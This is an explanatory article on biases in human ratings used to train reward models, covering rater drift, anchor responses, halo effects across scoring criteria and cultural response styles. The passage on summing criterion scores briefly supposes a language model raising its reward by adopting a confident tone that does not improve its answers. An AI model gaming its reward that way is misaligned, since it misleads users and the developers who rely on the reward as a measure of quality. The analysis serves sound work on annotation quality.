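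Shuffling the order of an annotator's responses doesn't change the mix. If one annotator rates mostly a weak model's answers and another rates mostly a strong model's, range effects will make the first look lenient whatever the order. Randomly assigning every annotator responses from the same pool gives them similar contexts, but their standards could still shift together if the pool improves over the following weeks.

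Practice items have some direct experimental support. In *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations* (Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach, 2015), 57 handball coaches graded 20 videos of young players, in a new random order for each coach. Some coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test. In the first ten videos of a dribbling course, these coaches gave the best or worst grade 7.3% of the time, while coaches who had no preview did so 1.3% of the time. In the last ten, the figures were 6.0% and 5.3%. Results for a gymnastics test were similar but weaker.

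Those percentages are based on few grades. The coaches with no preview gave only two extreme grades in the first half of the dribbling test. When Fasold and colleagues also counted the second-best and second-worst grades as extreme, the early avoidance disappeared in gymnastics. Nobody in the experiment watched four average performances first, so any warm-up might have helped. Practice items can't fix the effect of rank. In the earlier table, the weak set and the third set have identical ends, yet the same response scores 5.65 in one and 4.15 in the other. Practice examples, like the anchor responses used to train raters, can also go out of date if a new model gives better answers than any of them.

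A developer can add the previous score to the rater's line from earlier:

y_ij = a_j q_i + b_j + β1 y_prev + e_ij

Subtracting the estimated β1 y_prev from each score then removes the average carry-over. But a rater who is in a generous mood for an hour also gives runs of high scores, which will inflate the estimate of assimilation. The estimate of q_i should come from other raters who saw the responses in different orders, or it will contain the same carry-over. The developer also needs a record of the order in which each rater saw the responses, since that order can't be reconstructed from the scores.

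## Do raters change over a long annotation campaign?

A rater's use of the scale can change over weeks or months. This change is called drift, and it is slower than the brief effect of the previous response on a rater's score. A rater might give a response a 5 in March and the same response a 4 in June. A single offset estimated from all of that rater's scores would then be too low for March and too high for June.

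### Four ways a rater can change

Suppose a rater scores the same four responses, from worst to best, on a scale from 1 to 7 in weeks 1, 5 and 9.

| Change | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing severity | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Growing central tendency | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 4, 4, 5 |
| Loss of accuracy | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 2, 6 |
| Day-to-day instability | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |

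Suppose a rater gives four responses a 2, a 3, a 5 and a 6 in week 1, then scores them again in week 9. In this example, growing severity lowers the mean from 4 to 3 but leaves the responses in the right order. Growing central tendency, where scores move toward the middle of the scale, leaves the mean at 4 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1.6 to 0.7. Loss of accuracy, which fatigue might cause, changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation. The rater still gives a 2, a 3, a 5 and a 6, but to the wrong responses, and the correlation with the week 1 scores is only 0.3.

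The unstable rater was a point more generous in week 5, perhaps because of a good mood, and then went back to normal. A developer who stopped checking after week 5 would mistake this for growing leniency.

Adding a point to the severe rater's later scores corrects them. Spreading out the central rater's scores helps, but it can't separate the two responses that now both have a 4. No arithmetic can recover the correct order from the inaccurate rater's scores, so someone else has to score those responses again.

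Central tendency can also look like severity. By week 9, the rater in the second row takes a point off the best response and adds a point to the worst. If the developer only rechecked good responses, this rater would seem to have become stricter. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) analyses severity drift and central tendency together. To do the same, a developer needs to recheck responses from the whole range of quality.

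### Evidence from exams

Much of the research on drift comes from exams and other formal assessments. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group of raters who marked the writing paper of a national exam in English as a foreign language between 2002 and 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency weren't stable, so predicting them from one year's exam to the next was difficult, though not impossible. An annotator's offset estimated in one project may therefore be a poor guide to their offset in the next.

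Drift doesn't always follow a trend. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* describes an analysis by Hung and Wang (2012) of five raters who judged workers in different departments. The raters' severity followed no predictable pattern over time, although Rater 2 was always the most severe. A single offset would correct Rater 2's scores in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Rater 2 may not have been the most severe, though, because the comparison assumes that the departments had equally good workers.

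Raters in the same programme can also change in different ways. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature. As scoring progressed, some raters' accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. Correcting all raters for a common trend in severity would fix neither problem.

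Changes in how raters score can still have only a small effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports on three rounds of testing between 2016 and 2018. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, and scoring of short answers in English became slightly more severe. For English essays, raters became slightly more severe on some criteria and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose score ranges were 432 to 582 points wide.

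That is more reassuring for students than for developers of reward models. A student's total combines many scores, so severity on one question can offset leniency on another, but a reward model that learns from each rating separately doesn't benefit from this offsetting. Measurement Inc. is also paid to score tests, so it has an interest in finding that scoring is stable.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

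The most direct way to check a rater's consistency is to ask for the same judgment twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items within a single session, so annotators might have remembered their earlier answers.

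Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive, and labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time. Two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time, so a worker's earlier label predicted their later one only slightly better than another worker's label did. No worker repeated their own labels more than 81.5% of the time.

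These figures probably understate consistency on ordinary data, because the researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about. They also don't show that anyone drifted. Suppose a worker has a fixed probability p of calling a particular post offensive, and decides afresh each time. The chance of giving the same label twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

With p at 0.85, this is 74.5%, almost the same as the workers' 74.4% on the offensive-language task. A worker whose standard never changed could therefore be this inconsistent just by departing from their usual answer 15% of the time.

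Varying the gap between the two judgments helps tell noise from drift. With noise alone, agreement is the same after a month as after an hour, whereas drift makes it fall as the gap grows. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two experiments that found such a fall. Li and colleagues (2010) asked annotators to match words with their translations again after one week, two weeks or a month, and found that consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found the same for ratings on a scale, with gaps from a few minutes to a few days. But memory also fades, so agreement after short gaps may be high partly because annotators remember their first answers.

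The direction of the changes is better evidence. If an annotator rescores 100 responses and 26 scores change, 13 up and 13 down looks like noise, but 5 up and 21 down probably means the annotator has become stricter. This check has to be done separately for each annotator, because one becoming stricter can cancel out another becoming more lenient.

Agreement between different annotators is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets at times of their own choosing. When all the labels for a tweet arrived within a minute of each other, agreement was almost perfect, with a kappa of 0.98. When they arrived more than a day apart, kappa was about 0.65. The average gap between labels grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh, which the paper attributes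 to academic pressure on the annotators.

Drift could explain this, but the later batches also contained different tweets, and busy annotators may have been less careful. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a subjective task, and annotators who label the same tweet within the same minute may be discussing it. To show drift, the researchers would need the same annotators to label some of the early tweets again.

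### Better responses or a more generous rater?

A developer who watches an annotator's average score rise from 4.0 in January to 4.6 in June can't tell whether the annotator has become more lenient. Newer models may have supplied the June responses, and those responses may be better. If the slope is 1 and random errors average out, the change in the mean score is

change in mean = change in quality + change in offset

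A rater's average score can change because the rater has changed or because the quality of the responses has. Anchor responses make it possible to separate these causes because their text, and therefore their quality, is the same in January and June. Any change in their average score comes from the rater. For the three annotators below, scores for new responses rose by the same amount.

| Annotator | New responses, January to June | Same anchors, January to June | Drift | Improvement in quality |
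|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.0 to 4.6 | 4.0 to 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| E | 4.0 to 4.6 | 4.0 to 4.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| F | 4.0 to 4.6 | 4.0 to 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

Annotator E's responses haven't improved at all, while F's have improved by almost twice as much as the raw scores suggest.

Comparing two annotators' scores on the same responses each month won't reveal a change they share. If both become half a point stricter, they will agree as well in June as they did in January. Zhang and Esposito's adjustment for their two interview reviewers has this weakness.

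Drift can bias a reward model in the same way as the strict and lenient teams in the earlier length example. If all the annotators drift like F, and the newer models use more headings than the old ones, the reward model can learn that headings are worth up to half a point less than they are. Mixing old and new models' responses in every batch prevents this, but the developer has to save some of January's responses for June.

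### How many anchors, and which ones?

If the difference between a rater's two scores for the same response has a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 anchors give an estimate of drift with a standard error of 0.22. That is barely enough to detect F's half-point fall. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 100 anchors per rater, which is a lot of paid work that produces no new training data.

Fatigue is even harder to detect. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford simulated raters with known changes and tested whether statistical checks could identify them. The checks worked well for moderate or large changes in central tendency and extreme responding. For practice and fatigue, they had a better than even chance of finding an affected rater only when the effect was very large.

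Anchors detect a shift in severity more easily than fatigue. A shift in severity moves all the anchor scores in the same direction, so it shows up in their average. Fatigue makes the errors larger in both directions, and measuring the size of errors takes more data. Even if experts have agreed on the right scores, 20 anchors measure the standard deviation of a rater's errors with a standard error of roughly 16%. Comparing two periods raises that to about 23%, so a rater whose errors had grown by a quarter would be hard to distinguish from one who hadn't changed.

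If the developer picks anchors because the rater scored them highly in January, they will tend to score lower in June even if the rater hasn't changed, because some of the January scores were high by luck. Suppose quality averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Responses that scored 6 in January then have an average quality of only 5, so they will average about 5 in June, and the rater will seem to have become a point stricter. Choosing anchors at random, or by scores from independent experts, avoids this.

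The anchors should look like ordinary responses, since a rater who recognises a test may take extra care. They should also be hard to remember, because a rater who remembers giving an anchor a 5 may repeat the 5 to be consistent, which hides drift.

### Putting time into the model

To model drift in severity, a developer can give each rater a separate offset for each period:

y_ijt = a_j q_i + b_jt + e_ijt

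Here t is the period, such as a week, and b_jt is rater j's offset in that period. If each rater scores only a few anchors a week, the weekly offsets will be noisy. A random walk steadies them by assuming that each offset is the previous one plus a small random step:

b_jt = b_j,t−1 + u_jt

The model estimates the typical size of the weekly steps from the data. If the steps are close to zero, a rater's offset hardly moves, and if they are large, the estimated offset for each week depends mostly on that week's scores. Even with steps of 0.1 points a week, a rater will typically have moved by about 0.4 points after 16 weeks, because the spread of a random walk grows with the square root of time.

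Both versions still need overlap between periods. With a slope of 1, you could add half a point to the quality of every June response and subtract half a point from every rater's June offset, and the predicted scores would not change. Anchors rule this out because their quality has to be the same in both months. Without anchors, a random walk will attribute gradual changes partly to the raters and sudden jumps mostly to the responses, because it assumes that raters change slowly.

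In principle, a few shared responses between each month and the next are enough to link a whole campaign, but the errors accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.6. Using the same anchor responses in the first and last months allows a direct comparison with a standard error of 0.2, though raters are then more likely to recognise the anchors.

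Changes in accuracy need a different term. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let raters' discrimination, which is how sharply their scores distinguish better work from worse, change smoothly with the number of items they have rated:

log φ_irt = λ_i + ξ_r + ν_t

In their notation, φ is the discrimination of rater r on criterion i, λ and ξ are the contributions of the criterion and the rater, and ν_t is the change at position t in the sequence. A flexible curve for ν can rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire. Suppose a response is one logit above the point at which a rater is equally likely to give a 4 or a 5. With φ at 1, the rater chooses the 5 over the 4 about 73% of the time. If fatigue halves φ, that falls to 62%.

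Mignemi and colleagues use one curve for all raters, so it describes the average rater. If half the raters improve with practice while the other half tire, the curve could stay flat. The model does separate gradual change from the influence of the previous item, which a simpler model might not do.

### When feedback makes things worse

The obvious response to drift is to tell the rater about it. This can backfire if the apparent drift is really day-to-day instability. Suppose a rater's severity varies randomly around a steady average, and every morning the developer reports how far off the previous day's scores were. A rater who was half a point too harsh on Monday tries to be half a point more generous on Tuesday. But Monday's harshness was random and would have gone away anyway, so Tuesday's scores come out too high on average. If the rater compensates fully every day, the offset on day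 t becomes

b_t = e_t − e_(t−1)

where e_t is that day's random variation. The variance of the offset is now twice what it would have been without feedback, and its standard deviation is 41% larger.

A developer can reduce this overcorrection by waiting for several checks to point the same way, or by reporting only part of the estimated change. If true drift has a standard deviation of 0.3 points across raters and the estimate has a standard error of 0.22, the best guess is about 65% of the estimate:

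0.3² / (0.3² + 0.22²) = 0.65

Annotator F's apparent fall of 0.5 points would then become a fall of about 0.33. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

Feedback also complicates the statistics, because a rater may change abruptly after receiving it. A random-walk model with small steps will spread the jump over several weeks, so the developer should record the date of the feedback and allow a larger step at that point. For a shift in severity, it may be simpler to give no feedback and correct the scores afterwards. Correcting the scores won't work for a tired rater, who needs a break or a smaller workload.

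## Why do scores on different criteria rise and fall together?

In many rating projects, raters score each response on several criteria, and those scores tend to rise and fall together. An answer that scores high for accuracy usually scores high for coherence too. Accurate answers may really be more coherent, or the scores may reflect a halo effect, in which a rater who likes an answer scores it generously on every criterion.

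Thorndike (1920) introduced the term "halo effect" after studying how US Army officers rated the men under them. The army told officers to judge physique, intelligence, leadership and character independently. Yet in the ratings of 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. For three other raters, physique had average correlations of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

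Thorndike called the correlations "too high and too even". The evenness is more persuasive, since few people would expect a cadet's intelligence to correlate with his physique almost as strongly as with his leadership. But Thorndike had no independent measurements of the cadets, so he was judging "too high" by what he found plausible.

### True and illusory halo

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, follow earlier researchers in distinguishing true halo, which is the real relationship between criteria, from illusory halo, which is the part that raters add. True halo isn't an error. If a model's answers are less coherent when it gets facts wrong, scores for accuracy and coherence will rise and fall together however carefully people rate the answers.

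A small model shows why the correlation between scores can't separate the two. For one rater, let the score for response i on criterion c be

y_ic = q_ic + h_i + e_ic

Here q_ic is the response's quality on that criterion, and e_ic is random error. The impression h_i is the same for every criterion but differs between responses. If each quality has a variance of 1, the true correlation between two criteria is ρ, and the impression and the error have variances V_h and V_e, then

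observed correlation = (ρ + V_h) / (1 + V_h + V_e)

The top line is what the two scores share, and the bottom line is the variance of each score.

| True correlation ρ | Impression V_h | Random error V_e | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

An observed correlation of 0.6 could come from a rater with a strong halo, or from a rater with no halo scoring qualities that really correlate at 0.6. Random error can also hide a halo completely. If a halo raises the correlation from a true 0.4 to 0.6, random error with a variance of 0.75 brings it back down to 0.4, although the halo is as strong as before.

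The formula treats the impression as unrelated to the true correlation between the qualities. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error in performance ratings*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) found some support for this. The size of the halo error didn't depend on how strongly the qualities were truly correlated.

Eckes and Jin describe three ways that illusory halo can arise. A rater may form a general impression that affects every score, may fix on one striking feature such as neat handwriting, or may not understand how the criteria differ. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994) compared these explanations and found the first the most defensible. Clearer definitions of the criteria should help a rater who confuses coherence with accuracy, but may do little for one who simply likes the answer.

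### Ways to separate them

One option is to have experts score the same responses and check whether ordinary raters' scores on different criteria correlate more strongly than the experts' scores do. But experts are expensive and may show halo effects too.

Another approach is to give each rater only one criterion. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2015) divided essay raters into six groups. Four groups each scored a single criterion, one scored several criteria, and one gave an overall score. Lai and colleagues found evidence of illusory halo in the group that scored several criteria. They also concluded that the criteria captured at most two distinguishable qualities, which means much of the agreement between scores may have been real.

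In the model above, with no random error, one rater's scores for accuracy and coherence correlate at 0.6. If different raters score the two criteria and form unrelated impressions, the correlation is only 0.27, which is below the true 0.4 because each rater's impression acts as noise. This noise doesn't change the covariance between raters, so covariances are better for measuring the effect of the impression. The covariance is 0.9 within a rater and 0.4 between raters, and the difference of 0.5 is the variance of the impression. Whenever two people have scored all the criteria for the same responses, a developer can estimate the between-rater covariance by pairing one person's accuracy scores with the other's coherence scores.

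Both methods miss impressions that raters share. If neat formatting makes everyone more generous, accuracy and coherence scores will rise together even when different people score each criterion.

An experiment can detect shared impressions by changing one attribute and leaving the others alone. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Students liked him more in the warm version (5.48 versus 3.18 on an 8-point scale). Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students also rated his accent worse in the cold version.

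The instructor might have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions to 34 other students with the sound off. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both, but they couldn't judge his accent. Most of the original students denied that liking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version believed instead that his irritating features had made them dislike him.

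A developer could run a similar test by adding a factual error to an answer and having new raters score its coherence. The error must not change the answer's coherence, as it would if it contradicted the next paragraph.

A cheaper test uses the residuals from a statistical model. A residual is the difference between a score and the score the model predicts from the response's overall quality, the criterion's difficulty and the rater's severity. If a rater's residuals for accuracy and coherence tend to be positive for the same responses, the rater may have formed an impression of those responses that other raters don't share. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured halo in language models this way and found that scoring each criterion in a separate call halved it.

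Residuals can also mislead. If only one person rated a response, the estimate of its quality absorbs that person's impression and leaves little of it in the residuals. If a response has good grammar and vocabulary but a weak argument, each rater's residuals for grammar and vocabulary will both be positive, which is true halo.

### Classifying raters

Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, proposed a model that sorts raters into those with illusory halo and those without. It extends the many-facet Rasch model. With the notation adapted, the log-odds that rater j gives response i category k rather than k − 1 on criterion c are

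q_i − (1 − x_j)(d_c + τ_ck) − x_j(d* + τ*_k) − s_j

Here q_i is the response's quality, s_j is the rater's severity, d_c is the criterion's difficulty, and τ_ck adjusts that difficulty for each category. x_j is 0 for a normal rater and 1 for a halo rater. When it is 1, a single general difficulty d* and one set of category adjustments τ*_k replace the separate values for each criterion.

Suppose correctness has a difficulty of 1 and structure has a difficulty of −1, with everything else at zero. A normal rater choosing between two adjacent categories picks the higher one 27% of the time for correctness and 73% for structure. A halo rater picks it 50% of the time for both. If the criteria were equally difficult, the two raters would behave identically, and we couldn't use the model to tell them apart.

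Eckes and Jin report that the model classified over 99% of raters correctly in Jin and Chiu's simulations. It needed enough responses per rater and was more accurate with more criteria. In three real datasets, Jin and Chiu found illusory halo even among experienced raters, though it was less likely with more criteria.

Eckes and Jin then applied the model to two small sets of TestDaF essays. In the first, 18 raters scored 307 candidates on three criteria, and there was no convincing evidence of halo raters. In the second, 12 raters scored 206 candidates on nine criteria, and the model classified three raters as halo raters with high confidence. Allowing for halo changed a candidate's rank by only about one place on average in both sets, and the model fitted no better than one without halo. Eckes and Jin caution that halo raters were harder to detect because each rater scored few essays and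 the criteria were similar in difficulty.

The small effect on ranks may also come from how the model defines halo. The model has no term for one rater's impression of one response, the h_i in the earlier equation. Its halo raters ignore differences between criteria but still judge each candidate's overall quality without bias. That may be why Jin and Chiu found that ignoring halo distorted the estimates of criterion difficulty and rater severity but not the estimates for the people being rated. A rater who scores one essay too high on every criterion because it opens well could distort the ranks more without being classified as a halo rater.

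Halo is also not necessarily a lasting trait of a rater. *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater, Ratees, or the Specific Behaviors Observed?* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) measured how consistent raters' halo was in a laboratory study. The average stability coefficient was 0.20 when the behaviour they watched changed and 0.18 when both the people and the behaviour changed. A developer therefore may not be able to tell from one batch whether a rater will show halo in the next.

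Newer models relax the yes-or-no classification of halo. *An Item Response Theory Model Considering Halo Effects in Performance Assessment* (Kitakaze and Uto, 2026) allows halo to vary by degree and to come from the people being rated as well as the raters. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds rating time, which scoring software records automatically.

### Is halo common, and is it harmful?

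Psychologists have disagreed about both questions. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, cite Cooper (1981) for the view that a rater's overall impression strongly influences ratings of specific attributes. In the traditional account, halo is also common, inflates correlations and does harm. Murphy and colleagues reviewed the research and judged every major element of this account wrong or problematic. They proposed a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because those measures mix true and illusory halo. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, had already complained that researchers had no agreed definition of halo.

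Murphy and Reynolds (1988) also pointed out in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* that there was little evidence that observed correlations respond to real ones. Raters may be reporting their beliefs about which qualities go together. But even if real correlations do affect observed ones, the effect would be hard to see in noisy ratings. With an impression variance of 0.5 and an error variance of 0.75, raising the true correlation from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the observed one only from 0.40 to 0.49.

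A general impression can make scores more accurate. Suppose accuracy and coherence each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of 0.4, and a rater perceives each with random error that has a variance of 1. If the rater judges each criterion separately, the best possible estimates have an average squared error of 0.50. A rater who also uses their perception of each criterion to help judge the other can reduce this to 0.48. The resulting scores correlate at 0.57, so a developer who compared that with the true 0.4 would think these more accurate ratings had a halo problem.

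This benefit depends on the impression coming from qualities the developer wants to measure. Nisbett and Wilson's experiment shows that the impression can come from something else, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when people rate text.

### Correlations in reward-model data

HelpSteer2's predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), used the same five criteria but only one annotator per response. Wang and colleagues report how each of the other four criteria correlated with helpfulness in both datasets, and how well HelpSteer2's annotators agreed with one another.

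| Criterion | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

*HelpSteer* takes such figures to suggest that correctness and coherence influence how helpful an answer seems. Annotators who found an answer helpful could also have given it more credit for correctness. Much of the 0.94 correlation is probably true halo, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful.

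There is a rough way to check for shared errors. Random error limits how strongly two sets of scores can correlate. If one rating has a reliability of 0.79, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.92:

3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92

Even if helpfulness and correctness were the same quality, averages of three ratings with independent errors should correlate at no more than about 0.92. The reported figure is slightly higher. This is weak evidence that an annotator's errors on the two criteria are correlated, because the excess is small and the calculation assumes that each score averages three ratings and that kappa measures reliability. Differences in severity between annotators could also produce the excess, because a strict annotator marks down both criteria.

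Halo could still be present despite the lower correlations. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2 and so varied little, which Wang and colleagues give as the likely reason the correlation fell from 0.63. Complexity and verbosity are more descriptive than evaluative, so an annotator who likes an answer has no obvious reason to score it higher on them.

More recent datasets offer less direct evidence. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators chose between responses and explained their choices. About half of the explanations used words related to correctness, about half used words related to coherence, and 31% mentioned length or detail. These may not be the real reasons for their choices, since Nisbett and Wilson's students were often wrong about theirs. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found little correlation between people's choices of personalised answers and the five HelpSteer2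 criteria, but the criterion scores came from a reward model, which can reproduce any halo in its training data.

### Adding up the scores

A developer who combines five criteria into one reward might expect the errors to average out. Independent errors do, but a shared impression doesn't. If every criterion has the same error variances, the error in the average of C criteria has a variance of

V_h + V_e / C

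If the error shared by all criteria and the error specific to each one both have a variance of 0.5, a single criterion has an error variance of 1. Averaging five criteria reduces it to 0.6, whereas five independent errors of the same size would average to 0.2. Even a hundred criteria couldn't bring it below 0.5, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error. Nor does it reduce the effect of a rater's severity if that severity affects every criterion equally.

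Adding raters reduces the error that remains when each rater scores more criteria. Three raters who each score all five criteria and form separate impressions bring the error variance down to 0.2 with 15 scores. Five raters who score one criterion each reach the same level with only five scores, but the developer then has to account for how severe each of the five is and can't easily compare criteria within a rater.

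With enough training data, a reward model can average out impressions that vary randomly between raters. But an impression caused by a feature of the text biases the reward, just as an uneven split between strict and lenient raters does. Suppose a confident tone raises every criterion score by 0.3 without improving the answer. The reward for confident answers is 0.3 too high if it averages five criteria, or 1.5 too high if it sums them. A language model trained on that reward can raise its scores for accuracy, coherence and helpfulness at once by sounding confident.

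Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. This could work for length because annotators can score it without approving or disapproving of it. But none of the five criteria covers tone, so the reward model has no separate output for it, and any credit annotators give for a confident tone goes into the scores for those criteria.

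## Do people from different cultures use rating scales differently?

Scores on separate questions can correlate even without a halo effect, because some people agree with almost everything or keep choosing the ends of the scale. *Response Styles in Survey Research* (Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, 2013) reviews research on these habits and gives an example in which people's concern for their health correlated at 0.28 with their ethnocentrism, a preference for one's own group. The correlation fell to 0.02 after Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) controlled for response styles.

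Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Survey researchers also study extreme responding and central tendency, which they call midpoint responding. If these habits differ between countries, and annotators in each country score different kinds of responses, a reward model trained on the scores can learn differences in habit as differences in quality.

### Separating the habit from the opinion

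To measure acquiescence, researchers can use pairs of statements with opposite meanings. Suppose a survey includes "The assistant's answers are too long" and, several pages later, "The assistant's answers are short enough". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), a simple model of the two scores is

first score = 4 + v + a

second score = 4 − v + a

Here v is the person's opinion about length and a is their acquiescence. The average of the two scores minus 4 gives a, and half the difference between them gives v. Someone who answers 6 and 4 has an opinion of 1 and an acquiescence of 1. Someone who answers 5 and 3 has the same opinion and no acquiescence. If they had rated only the first statement, these two people would seem to disagree by a point.

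Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas warn that good reversed statements are hard to write, and that people may answer them oddly because they interpret them differently. Acquiescence matters more when annotators have to agree or disagree with a statement like "this answer is harmful" than when they rate quality directly, since a direct rating gives them no statement to agree with.

Researchers measure extreme and midpoint responding by counting how often a person chooses the end or middle categories over many unrelated questions. The questions should be unrelated because someone who strongly agrees with ten statements about climate change may just care about the climate, but if they also choose the ends for questions about breakfast and train travel, they probably have a habit of choosing the ends. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend 5 extra questions per response style in an ordinary survey and 10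 to 14 in a study of the styles themselves.

Extreme responding can move an average up or down. It appears as a steep slope around the midpoint in the rater's line described earlier. Suppose two groups have identical opinions, but the first has a slope of 0.8 and the second has a slope of 1.4. If their opinion of a good response averages 5, the first group's mean score is 4.8 and the second's is 5.4. If their opinion of a bad response averages 3, the means are 3.2 and 2.6. The second group looks more lenient about good responses and more severe about bad ones.

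### Comparisons between countries

In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) counted how often high-school students used the midpoint and the two ends of the scale on 57 seven-point questions about school and daily life.

| Students | Number | Average uses of the midpoint | Average uses of either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 944 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
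| Taiwan | 1,357 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 687 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 2,174 | 11.7 | 15.0 |

Japanese students chose the midpoint for 30% of the questions and American students for 21%. Canadian students used the ends of the scale about as often as Japanese and Taiwanese students did, so use of the ends didn't differ consistently between East and West. The questions were also related to each other, so some students may have chosen the midpoint because they had moderate views about school.

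Chen and colleagues tested whether these habits could explain the differences between national averages. They merged the three categories on each side of the midpoint, and in a second test they also dropped the midpoint answers. Japanese and American averages had originally differed significantly on 47 questions, and they still differed on 46 in the first test and 47 in the second. For Canada and the United States, where the original differences were smaller, the number fell from 27 to 16 in both tests. Neither test removes acquiescence, because a student who agrees out of habit is still counted as agreeing.

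Anne-Wil Harzing compared response styles in 26 countries in 2006 and describes the results in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017). Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the highest use of the midpoint. People in mainland China and Hong Kong also used the midpoint often and the ends rarely, while Malaysia and India showed nearly the reverse pattern. Northern and Western Europeans acquiesced less than Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans. Nationality didn't explain all the differences, because Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between Malays and people in China.

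A stricter comparison keeps the thing being rated the same. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, had 2,965 university students rate 30 fictional people on five-point scales. Short descriptions portrayed these people as anything from very careless to very conscientious. For each student, the researchers set aside the midpoint answers and calculated the share of the rest that fell at either end:

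extreme responding = (n₁ + n₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₄ + n₅)

where n₁ is the number of times the student chose category 1, and so on. Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan had the lowest averages. Several African samples, Malaysia, the Philippines and Poland were among the highest. But the highest of all 22 samples came from Changchun in mainland China, and the lowest came from Hong Kong, two places with similar styles in Harzing's study.

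Studies relating national response styles to broad features of culture have produced conflicting results. Harzing found more acquiescence in countries with greater power distance, where people more readily accept large inequalities of power. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that a 19-country study by Johnson and colleagues (2005) found less acquiescence in such countries. Both studies found that extreme responding rises with power distance. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas also cite one study that linked individualism to more extreme responding, another that linked it to less, and a third that found no consistent effect.

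Question format may explain some of the conflict. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in response style changed with the format. A correction estimated from a five-point agreement scale may therefore be wrong for a slider from 1 to 100.

### Most of the variation is within countries

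In two studies, at least nine tenths of the variation in extreme responding and midpoint use was between people in the same country. Differences between samples accounted for 8.2% of the variance in extreme responding among Mõttus and colleagues' students, and 5.7% of the variance in their midpoint use. Chen and colleagues' results imply about 2% for extreme responding and 10% for midpoint use.

If extreme responding follows a bell curve, a share of 8.2% means that the standard deviation of national averages is about 0.3 times the standard deviation within a country. If a country's average is one between-country standard deviation above the mean, a random person from there would respond more extremely than a random person from the average country only 58% of the time. Subtracting a national average from an annotator's scores would therefore leave most of the annotator's personal habit in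 place.

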